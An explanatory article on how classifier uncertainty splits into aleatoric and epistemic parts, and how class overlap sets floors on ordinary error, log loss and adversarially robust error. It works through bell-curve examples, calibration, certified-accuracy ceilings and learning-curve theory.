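# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in classifiers: how class overlap limits what more training data can fix

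## What a classifier's uncertainty is made of

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scans into tumour and no tumour. Most current classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most output a probability for each class rather than a single answer. When no class gets a probability near 100%, machine learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) exists because the same input can belong to more than one class, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) exists because the training data did not fully determine the right probabilities. More training data ought to reduce epistemic uncertainty, but buying data to reduce aleatoric uncertainty looks like a waste of money.

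### The output and the thing it estimates

A neural network that reads digits computes one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the result is 67%, 24% and 9%. The outputs are positive and add up to one for any input, including an image that is not a digit. They therefore have the form of probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, describe the outputs of such methods as at best "pseudo-probabilities".

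A classifier's predicted probabilities are correct when they equal the class posterior, written η(x), which is the true probability of each class given the input x. With two classes, η(x) is a single number, the probability of the positive class. If 70% of all cases with exactly the input x are positive, η(x) is 0.7. This number depends on the population and on what the input records about each case, not on the model. We can't observe it directly, because in most datasets each input appears only once, with one label. Training has to estimate it from the labels of similar inputs.

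If we knew η(x), the best rule would be to pick the most probable class every time. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest any classifier can reach on those inputs. (The "naive Bayes" algorithm also picks the most probable class, but it estimates the probabilities by assuming that features are independent of one another within each class.) At an input where η(x) is 0.7, the Bayes classifier is wrong 30% of the time. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that remains when η(x) is known, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about η(x) itself.

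### Two coins and two images

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same predicted probability. Thousands of tosses have shown that one coin is fair, so its probability of heads is 50%. Another coin comes from a stranger and might be biased. If every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the average of those probabilities is also 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use these two coins to argue that a single probability cannot express the difference, and they cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

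The difference appears once we toss the coins. Suppose each lands heads eight times out of ten. The probability of heads stays at 50% for the coin with the long record, but Bayes' rule moves it to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, for the stranger's coin.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not matter to someone who must bet immediately at fixed odds. A US panel on earthquake hazard illustrated this with a coin flip in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press). The uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic once the coin has landed but is still covered, yet a rational person should bet the same way in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter for a forced choice, but they reply that many decisions are not forced. A doctor can order another test or refer the patient to a specialist, and then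 it matters a good deal whether more information could settle the question.

For a classifier, a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is like the fair coin, and a sharp image of a kind absent from the training set, such as a shirt, is like the stranger's coin. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) set up almost exactly this comparison in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothing. The networks reliably spread their probability over several classes for the ambiguous digits. For the same picture of clothing, however, one network might give a flat output and another a sharply peaked one, though both had trained on the same data. A 50/50 output can therefore come from either kind of input, and a confident output can still come from an image unlike any in the training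 set.

When x is a shirt, η(x) has no true value, because the population of digits contains no shirts and so there is no share of sevens among them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore treat aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only for inputs of the same kind as the training data. Other inputs are out-of-distribution, and uncertainty about them is usually classed as epistemic. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list it alongside three other sources of epistemic uncertainty: too little data, training runs that reach different solutions, and a family of models too narrow to include the truth. They add that whether an unfamiliar input is detected depends on the method.

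### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a double-headed coin has 0. The entropy of a classifier's output is a natural score for total uncertainty, but it inherits the problem of the two coins, since both come out at exactly 1 bit.

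Mutual information can separate them. It is the amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another, on average. Suppose a drawer holds a double-headed coin and a double-tailed coin, and somebody tosses one of them at random. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Learning which coin it was removes all of it, so the mutual information between coin and outcome is 1 bit. With a coin already known to be fair there is nothing left to learn about the coin, and the mutual information is 0. In general, with Y for the outcome and θ for the unknown facts about the coin,

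H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + average of H(Y | θ).

The left side is total uncertainty. Researchers commonly take the mutual information I(Y; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, as the epistemic part and the remaining average as the aleatoric part.

For the stranger's coin, averaging the entropy over all biases from 0 to 1 gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information as the epistemic part. Complete ignorance about the coin counts as mostly aleatoric uncertainty because most of the coins it might be are themselves hard to predict. If thousands of tosses then show the coin to be fair, the total stays at 1 bit while the epistemic part falls to 0 and the aleatoric part rises to 1. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can therefore rise with more data, even though the coin is the same, because the first estimate averaged over biases that the data later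 ruled out.

Nobody can average over every neural network compatible with a training set, so practitioners often train a few separately, as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. If four networks each output 50%, their average is 50% and the mutual information is 0. If two output 0% and two output 100%, the average is still 50%, but the mutual information is 1 bit. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the first case to several doctors who each feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

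Another approach is to ask people instead of networks. If six people look at the blurred digit and four read a 1 while two read a 7, the soft label is 67% for 1 and 33% for 7. A majority vote would record only the 1. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that classifiers output a whole distribution, yet developers typically train them against the single winning class. They argue that where people legitimately disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their answers.

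In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six annotations per digit image. Annotators were unanimous on 60% of the ordinary digits in the sample but on only 19% of the ambiguous ones, which came from Mukhoti and colleagues' machine-generated set. On about a third of those ambiguous images, the class that most people chose differed from the top class in the machine-made label. The original labels of the ordinary digits came from the writing process, whereas annotators report what a reader sees, and for a badly written 7 the two can have different values of η(x). Six votes also give only a coarse estimate of either value.

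### Calibration is a different property

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain. Formally, for every value v that the predictor outputs, the share of positive cases among the inputs given that value must equal v.

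Calibration is a much weaker requirement than getting η(x) right, because it only constrains averages over groups of inputs that share a prediction. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* gives the extreme case, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall share of positive cases. Every input then falls into one group, and the share of positives in that group is the base rate by definition, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses the same construction and calls the result "perfectly-calibrated but useless".

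The constant predictor also shows why calibration cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, half the patients at each of two hospitals might have a certain disease. At the first hospital, the scans contain no information about the disease, so η(x) is 0.5 for every patient. At the second, the scans show it clearly, so η(x) is always 0 or 1. A predictor that outputs 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, with 1 bit of entropy per patient. At the first hospital, no predictor can do better, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. At the second, all of it is epistemic, and a competent model would remove it.

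Calibration is still useful. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that people who base decisions on calibrated predictions can act as though these were the true posterior. The hospital with the clear scans would order the right number of beds, but it would not know which patients to put in them.

Calibration scores computed on finite samples can favour a constant guess over the true probabilities. The most common score, expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a case in which always answering 50% gives an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while reporting the exact true probabilities gives an error of at least 1/3. This can happen when every true probability is slightly different, because each stated value, such as 0.4, then occurs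 only once and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

Recalibrating an ensemble in the usual way does not correct the balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty either. The standard method, temperature scaling, adjusts a single parameter that makes all predictions flatter or all of them sharper. Heiss and colleagues note that the resulting confidence can be right on average but still too high on unfamiliar inputs and too low on familiar ones.

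### From earthquakes to neural networks

Before deep learning, engineers who assessed the risk of rare disasters used the distinction to separate the randomness of events such as earthquakes from gaps in their own understanding of faults and ground motion. The guidance that the earthquake panel reviewed defined epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge about a phenomenon, and aleatory uncertainty (the engineers' spelling) as inherent in a random phenomenon. Under these definitions, more data and research could reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The panel objected that the dividing line depended on the choice of model, and called the classification ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) takes a pragmatic approach, classing uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to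 reduce it by gathering data or refining the model.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Robin Senge and colleagues with the first explicit case for distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, in a 2014 paper on medical decisions. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to deep learning, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey then organised the field around it. Most later work assumes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grows and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. Kendall and Gal wrote that epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data". But researchers dispute what counts as "reducible", and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind can contradict the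 mutual-information measure of it.

Kendall and Gal tested the claim on networks that label each pixel of a street scene. As they increased the training set from a quarter of the images to half to all of them, their epistemic estimate, a variance across repeated randomised runs of the network, fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 to 0.00136. The aleatoric estimate, an entropy, showed no clear trend, going from 0.106 to 0.156 to 0.111. When they tested the fully trained network on indoor scenes, which it had never been trained on, the epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, as the theory predicts. But the aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, to 0.264, even though Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their experiment on estimating depth from photographs fits that conclusion better, since the aleatoric estimate barely changed.

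## How class overlap sets a floor on error and on robustness

A classifier that names class k for an input x is wrong with probability 1 − ηₖ(x), where ηₖ(x) is the true probability of class k at x. If three classes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at some input, the error probabilities for naming them are 50%, 70% and 80%. Naming the most probable class always gives the lowest error probability at that input. Because the choice at one input does not affect the error probability at any other, the Bayes classifier, which names the most probable class at every input, has the lowest possible average error.

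The Bayes error R* is this lowest average. With E for the average over the population,

R* = E[1 − maxₖ ηₖ(X)].

With two classes, the less probable class has probability min(η, 1 − η), so

R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

At a single input, the error probability of the best answer is at most (K − 1)/K with K classes, which is 50% with two classes. It reaches that maximum when all the classes are equally likely.

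We can take the word "overlap" literally. For each class, draw a curve that shows how densely its cases lie at each value of x, scaled by the class's share of the population. Let π be the share of positives, f₁ and f₀ the densities of the positive and negative classes, and f the density of all inputs together. The positive curve then has height πf₁(x), which equals η(x)f(x), and the negative curve has height (1 − π)f₀(x), which equals (1 − η(x))f(x). Averaging min(η, 1 − η) over the inputs therefore gives

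R* = ∫ min(πf₁(x), (1 − π)f₀(x)) dx,

which is the area that lies under both curves at once. The area is zero if the curves never overlap, and 50% if two equally common classes have identical curves.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose positives and negatives are equally common and the input is a single number x, such as a rescaled blood measurement. Among positives, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean +1. Among negatives, the mean is −1. Both curves have a variance of 1. The ratio of the negative curve to the positive curve at x works out to e^(−2x), so Bayes' rule gives

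η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

This crosses 1/2 at x = 0, so the Bayes classifier predicts "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. It misclassifies the 15.9% of positives that have x below 0, more than one standard deviation below the positive mean. By symmetry, it also misclassifies 15.9% of negatives, so R* is 15.9%.

| Input x | η(x) | Error probability of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
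| 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Most of the Bayes error comes from inputs near the boundary. About 24% of inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and they produce 58% of the error. The 16% of inputs that lie more than 2 from the boundary produce less than 1% of it.

A classifier with its boundary in the wrong place has an error rate above the floor. With the boundary at 0.5 instead of 0, for example, the error rate is 18.8%. A better estimate of η would remove the extra 2.9 points, but not the other 15.9.

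### The floor on log loss

Developers rarely train a network on its error count, because a small change to the weights usually doesn't change the count. They commonly use log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the actual class. As *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) sets out, the expected log loss at an input is the entropy of the true class probabilities plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities. The penalty is zero only if the two match, so the floor on expected log loss is the average entropy of the true class probabilities, which is the conditional entropy H(Y|X).

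For the bell curves, H(Y|X) is 0.51 bits. The label has 1 bit of entropy without x, so measuring x removes slightly less than half of the uncertainty.

A classifier can reach the error floor and still be far above the log-loss floor. Suppose it picks the more likely class on each side of 0 but always assigns that class a probability of 99%. Its error rate is 15.9%, the lowest possible, but its log loss is 1.07 bits, which is worse than assigning 50% every time.

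R* does not determine H(Y|X) either. Two-class tasks with a Bayes error of 15.9% can have a conditional entropy anywhere from 0.32 to 0.63 bits. At the low end, 32% of the inputs are equally likely to belong to either class, and the rest are certain. At the high end, every input has the same 84/16 split between its more likely and less likely class. The low end is much better for someone who can send hard cases to an expert, because at the high end all inputs are equally hard.

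### When the input may move

Small changes to an image, deliberately chosen and often invisible, can make an accurate network give the wrong answer. Researchers therefore also measure robust error, which counts a case with input x as an error if the classifier gives any input within a distance ε of x a label other than the case's own. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error.

For the bell curves with the boundary at 0 and ε = 0.5, a positive case at x = 0.3 is classified correctly, but an adversary can move it to −0.2, where it is misclassified. Only positives above 0.5 are safe, and 30.9% of positives lie below that. The same share of negatives lies above −0.5, so the robust error is 30.9%. Of this, 15.9 points are cases the classifier already gets wrong, and the other 15.0 are correctly classified cases within 0.5 of the boundary.

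Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that, for two bell curves of equal spread, the lowest robust error any boundary can achieve equals the ordinary Bayes error of the same curves with each mean moved inward by ε. The adversary's best plan is to push every positive towards the negatives and every negative towards the positives, which makes the two classes overlap more.

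| ε | Means after the move | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.9 and +0.9 | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 50% |

At ε = 1 the two curves coincide and x carries no usable information about the class. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that the boundary halfway between the means stays optimal up to ε = 1. Beyond that, the best a classifier can do is give every input the same label, which is wrong half the time but which no adversary can change.

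The idea also applies to distributions other than bell curves. Frank's analysis relies on an earlier minimax theorem: the lowest robust error equals the highest Bayes error that an adversary can create by moving the cases of each class by up to ε.

Robust error can have a floor even when the classes don't overlap in the original data. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, with every case above 0 positive and every case below 0 negative. Then η is always 0 or 1, and R* is zero. But with ε = 0.1, an adversary can move any case within 0.1 of the boundary across it, so the lowest possible robust error is 10%. The robustness requirement creates all of this overlap, since the label of an unaltered input has no aleatoric uncertainty. If a gap wider than 2ε separated the classes, the lowest possible robust error would be zero.

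### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

In the balanced example, the Bayes classifier is also the most robust classifier for any ε up to 1, so robustness doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. This depends on the classes being balanced. Dobriban and colleagues plot the same two curves for a population with 20% positives and ε = 0.5. Their formulas put the Bayes boundary at 0.69, where the ordinary error is 11.2% and the robust error is 20.8%, which is worse than calling everyone negative. The most robust boundary is at 1.39, where the robust error falls to 18.6% but the ordinary error rises to 13.7%. Moving the boundary to the right lowers the robust error because it protects more negatives than it exposes positives. No classifier of any size can have both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error on this population.

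Robust classification is also harder to work out. The argument at the start of this section no longer applies, because the answer at one input now affects the robust error at nearby inputs. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with three classes distributed as bell curves in a row, containing 35%, 30% and 35% of the cases. The middle class is the most probable near the centre, so the Bayes classifier gives it an interval of its own. But a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error, because that interval has two edges and a perturbation can push cases near either edge across it.

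In an example from Frank, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and η is 1/4 below 0 and 3/4 above it. With ε = 0.2, every boundary between −0.2 and 0.2 has the same robust error, 40%, but ordinary error ranges from 25% at the centre to 30% at the ends. A developer who looked only at robust error could therefore lose up to 5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy without gaining any robustness.

Ties also affect training. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that, for smooth enough data distributions, minimising a convex training loss under attack is guaranteed to minimise robust error if and only if the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same condition to relate training losses to robust error. The balanced bell curves meet this condition for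 any ε below 1, but Frank's tied example fails it for every ε above 0, even though its ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

For the bell curves with 20% positives, the optimal robust boundary is at 0.69/(1 − ε), so for small ε it is about 0.7ε from the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that, in general, this distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is regular enough, and at most of order √ε otherwise. Under the √ε bound, reducing ε to a hundredth of its size reduces the maximum distance only to a tenth. They contrast this with earlier results on the conflict between robustness and accuracy in simple families of classifiers. A sufficiently flexible family contains robust classifiers that stay close to the Bayes classifier.

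More training data cannot eliminate all of the extra error under adversarial attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the ordinary Bayes error R*. For the worst task in a broad family, the best achievable excess is the sum of a term that shrinks as the training set grows and a term that depends on the attack radius but not on the size of the training set. The second term remains even for a classifier built with full knowledge of η.

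The size of the permanent term depends on how η behaves near 1/2. If η crosses 1/2 smoothly and steadily, as in the bell curves, the term is roughly proportional to the radius, at 2.5 points for ε = 0.1 and 5.3 for ε = 0.2. If η is rough, it can cross 1/2 many times over short distances. Following those crossings leaves many inputs near a boundary and exposed to attack, while ignoring them misclassifies some inputs even without an attack. If η can change as fast as the square root of the distance, and the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case term that grows as the radius to the power 2/3. Making the attack radius eight times smaller then reduces that term only fourfold.

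They also find that at some attack sizes, no method can learn at the best possible rate for both ordinary error and robust error. A robust classifier needs to smooth over more of the fine detail in the data.

### Zhang and Sun's ceiling on certified accuracy

Testing a network with attacks can't prove that it is robust, since a stronger attack might succeed. Certified robust accuracy is the share of cases for which a verification program proves that the answer is correct and that no change within ε alters it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best result rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, according to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024). The paper proposes that class overlap is part of the reason for this slow progress, and calculates a ceiling of 67.49% for any classifier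 when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

Zhang and Sun treat robust training as giving each case's label to its whole neighbourhood. Where neighbourhoods overlap, an input gets labels from several cases. This convolves the data distribution with the neighbourhood, blurring it by averaging over every shift of up to ε. They prove that this blurring can never lower the Bayes error. In their experiments with ε = 0.15, the error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, whose densities vary more sharply.

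However, blurring can add much less error than a worst-case attack. For the bell curves at ε = 0.5, blurring raises the Bayes error only from 15.9% to 16.8%, while the lowest robust error is 30.9%. A random shift moves a case away from the boundary as often as towards it, whereas an adversary always chooses the harmful direction.

Zhang and Sun's best-known inequality doesn't use the blurred distribution at all. It puts the irreducible robustness error for K classes at no less than

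R* × K/(K − 1).

The derivation counts every input with an uncertain label as a complete failure. With K classes, the ordinary Bayes classifier has an error probability of at most (K − 1)/K at such an input. Replacing that with 100% multiplies the input's contribution to the total error by at least K/(K − 1). This minimum multiplier is 2 for two classes but only 1.11 for ten, so it explains very little of the gap on CIFAR-10.

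This argument depends on counting uncertain labels as failures. Zhang and Sun justify this by adding a condition to the usual definition of robustness. The prediction must also match every label with positive probability anywhere in the neighbourhood. If an input can be either a cat or a dog, no single prediction matches both, so no classifier can be robust at that input.

For the bell curves, this has the absurd consequence that every classifier fails on 100% of inputs, because η is strictly between 0 and 1 at every x and so every label is uncertain. This is true however small ε is, and even at x = 10, where the chance of a negative is about two in a billion.

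The inequality with the multiplier is weaker, but it also fails under the usual definition. For the bell curves, it gives a floor of 2 × 15.9%, or 31.7%, for every ε. The boundary at 0 falls below that floor, with 30.9% at ε = 0.5 and 18.4% at ε = 0.1. The inequality is correct for the stricter definition, but it does not limit the certified accuracy that researchers normally report.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge that existing studies use the looser definition and that their results could exceed the strict ceiling. When they applied the strict definition to trained networks, accuracy fell from 84.24% to nearly zero on Moons and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that such large drops may mean the robustness requirement needs rethinking. The near-zero result on Moons looks like a practical example of the bell-curve problem.

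The paper gives a separate formula for the looser definition, and the 67.49% comes from this formula. It counts every input within ε of the boundary as a failure and adds the ordinary errors elsewhere, which is the right calculation for the bell curves. But it averages over the blurred inputs instead of the original ones. At ε = 0.5 it gives a floor of 31.6%, slightly above the 30.9% that the boundary at 0 achieves, so the formula is a good approximation in this example but not a strict bound.

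On Moons the approximation fits well, since the formula gives a ceiling of 85.72% and certified training reached 84.24%. The ceiling for CIFAR-10 is more doubtful, because nobody knows the true densities and Zhang and Sun had to estimate them from the images. They calculated a ceiling of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255, but Frank cites a network with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a radius four times as large. Accuracy under attack can overstate true robustness, so Frank's example doesn't strictly refute the ceiling, but it makes the ceiling hard to rely on.

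Their figures for ordinary error raise a similar doubt. They put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) at 3.1% to 5.2%, but Frank cites ordinary accuracy above 99% on CIFAR-10. This may be because people's disagreement about a tiny photograph differs from the uncertainty in its recorded label, as with the badly written digits in the previous section.

Another definition counts only attacks that leave the true label unchanged, which *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls consistent attacks. If we treat the more probable class as the true label for the bell curves, any move that flips the Bayes classifier's answer also flips the true label. No consistent attack can then succeed against the Bayes classifier, and the extra 15.0 points at ε = 0.5 disappear. The choice of measure can also change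 conclusions about model size, because in the paper's linear models, adding parameters moved two versions of the consistent error in opposite directions over the range plotted.

### Tolerating a few bad neighbours

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the requirement differently. The answer at x must still be correct, but a share κ of the neighbourhood may receive a different answer. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, studied how this affects the upper bound on robust accuracy.

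With κ = 10% and ε = 0.5, the neighbourhood of a bell-curve input is an interval of length 1, and up to 0.1 of it may lie across the boundary. An input is then safe if it is at least 0.4 from the boundary instead of 0.5, so the lowest achievable error falls from 30.9% to 27.4%.

The relief is much greater in high dimensions. For inputs with n coordinates, each of which may change by up to ε, Zhang and Sun prove that an optimal classifier's probabilistically robust answers are also fully robust within a smaller radius,

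ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With one coordinate and κ = 10%, the guaranteed radius is 80% of ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, it shrinks to about 0.05% of ε. The ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy is therefore close to the ceiling on ordinary accuracy. In their experiments at 2/255, a network trained for probabilistic robustness reached 90.63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.12% certified accuracy in their earlier paper.

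They also show that the best rule is to choose the class predicted most often among the neighbours. Voting this way over 100 sampled neighbours raised the probabilistic robust accuracy of a network trained with ordinary data augmentation from 76.07% to 81.38%. The network trained specifically for the purpose gained only 0.14 points.

The higher ceiling comes with a much weaker guarantee. If disturbances are random, as with sensor noise, a 10% share of bad neighbours means at most a 10% chance of a changed answer. Zhang and Sun note that safety certification in fields such as aviation already uses thresholds on the probability of failure. An attacker, however, searches for bad neighbours deliberately and needs to find only one.

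## What more training data reduces, and what needs new measurements

A trained classifier's error rate is the sum of three parts:

error = R* + approximation error + estimation error.

The Bayes error R* remains even with the best possible rule. Approximation error is the extra error of the best classifier in the developer's model family, which may be too limited to contain the Bayes classifier. Estimation error arises because a finite training set doesn't identify that best member of the family. More training data reduces only the estimation error. (Terminology varies. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for what statisticians call estimation uncertainty.)

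For example, both low and high readings of a blood measurement x might point to a disease. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and η(x) is 90% below −0.5 and above 0.5, and 10% in between. R* is then 10%. A classifier with a single cut-off has an error rate of at least 30%, because it must misjudge one of the two outer ranges. Training on a million examples would place the cut-off very precisely but leave the error rate at 30%. Allowing a second cut-off would lower it to 10%.

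### A boundary halfway between two sample means

In the two-bell-curve example, the Bayes classifier has a single cut-off at 0, so a family of single cut-offs has no approximation error. A simple way to learn the cut-off is to take n examples of each class, compute the two sample means, and put the cut-off midway between them. The learned cut-off is 0 on average, with a variance of 1/(2n).

A misplaced boundary adds little error. If η is 0.55 at some input, the best answer is wrong 45% of the time and the other answer 55% of the time, so choosing the wrong class adds only 10 percentage points to the error rate at that input. In general it adds |2η(x) − 1|. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write the excess error as the average of this added error over all inputs, counting it as zero where the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier.

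For the bell curves, |2η(x) − 1| is close to |x| near the optimal boundary at 0, and the input density there is about 0.24. A boundary at a small distance t from 0 therefore has an excess error of about 0.24 × t²/2, or 0.12t². Since t² averages 1/(2n), the average excess error is about 0.06/n.

| Examples per class | Average excess error | Average total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 20.7% |
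| 10 | 0.6 points | 16.5% |
| 100 | 0.06 points | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 points | 15.9% |

After 100 examples per class, all the data in the world could remove only another 0.06 points.

### The margin condition

Near the boundary, choosing the wrong class adds little excess error, but finding the more probable class takes many labels. At an input where η is 0.55, a majority vote over 101 labels picks the less probable class about 16% of the time. Where η is 0.7, this almost never happens. How fast excess error falls with more training data therefore depends on how many inputs have η close to ½.

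The Tsybakov margin condition makes this precise. It requires constants C and α ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

share of inputs with 0 < |η(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most C·t^α.

A larger α means fewer inputs have η near ½. For the bell curves, 4.9% of inputs have η between 45% and 55%, and 9.8% have η between 40% and 60%. Doubling the width of the range doubles the share of inputs, so α is 1.

Audibert and Tsybakov study classifiers that estimate η and then pick the more probable class. They prove that if the chance of misestimating η(x) by more than δ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cnδ²) for some constant c, the excess error is at most of order n^(−(1+α)/2). This bound is of order 1/√n when α = 0 (which imposes no condition), 1/n when α = 1 (as in the table above), and 1/n² when α = 3. The last rate disproved a conjecture that the excess error could not fall faster than 1/n. If η stays a fixed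 distance away from ½ everywhere, the excess error falls exponentially.

These rates assume that η is easy to estimate. With many features and no known formula for η, learning can be very slow. For 20 features and an η that is smooth to second order, the worst-case excess error without a margin condition falls as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. If the margin condition holds with α = 1 and the inputs are well spread, it falls as n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much data.

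The margin condition is separate from the size of R*. A task in which every input has an 84/16 split has a Bayes error of about 16% but no inputs near ½, so a developer reaches that floor quickly, and further data doesn't reduce the error. The inputs that need the most data are those with η slightly above or below ½. Inputs with η exactly ½ don't slow learning, since both answers are equally good there.

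### Learning curves and plateaus

A learning curve plots error against the size of the training set. For the bell curves it is a constant plus a power law, 15.9% + 0.06/n. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for the same pattern in neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger slices of each dataset. For translation networks of a fixed size, the curve

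error = a·m^(−b) + c,

with m for the number of training examples, fitted very closely.

Hestness and colleagues interpret the constant c as the error left when the model has exhausted its capacity, so it includes approximation error and may be larger than R*. Their speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a network with 87 million stayed close to the best trend on larger datasets. A team that had trained only the smallest network could easily have mistaken its plateau for the Bayes error.

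When they let the networks grow with the data, the power law held up to larger datasets, but its exponent was much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 in most earlier theory. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the exponent b was 0.309, so halving the error took about nine times as many images. They thought most real tasks probably have an error floor, made up of the Bayes error and other causes such as mislabelled examples, but they had reached one only on toy problems.

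Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, offers a possible explanation for the small exponents. His toy learner memorises the label of every item it has seen and makes a mistake only when an item is new. If the items have probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, its expected error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ,

the probability that the next item is one it has never met. When a few items are common and a long tail of items is rare, as with words in a text, the error falls as a power law. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the error falls as n^(−0.5). If the frequency is proportional to 1/i^1.1, so that the tail is much heavier, it falls only as n^(−0.09).

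With noisy labels, Hutter's loss is the sum of three terms. The entropy of the labels is the only aleatoric term, and it stays constant as n grows. A second term, of order 1/n for squared loss, comes from estimating the label probabilities of items already seen. The third is the slow power law, which comes from items not yet seen. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but it shows how a learning curve can look almost flat while most of the remaining error is still epistemic.

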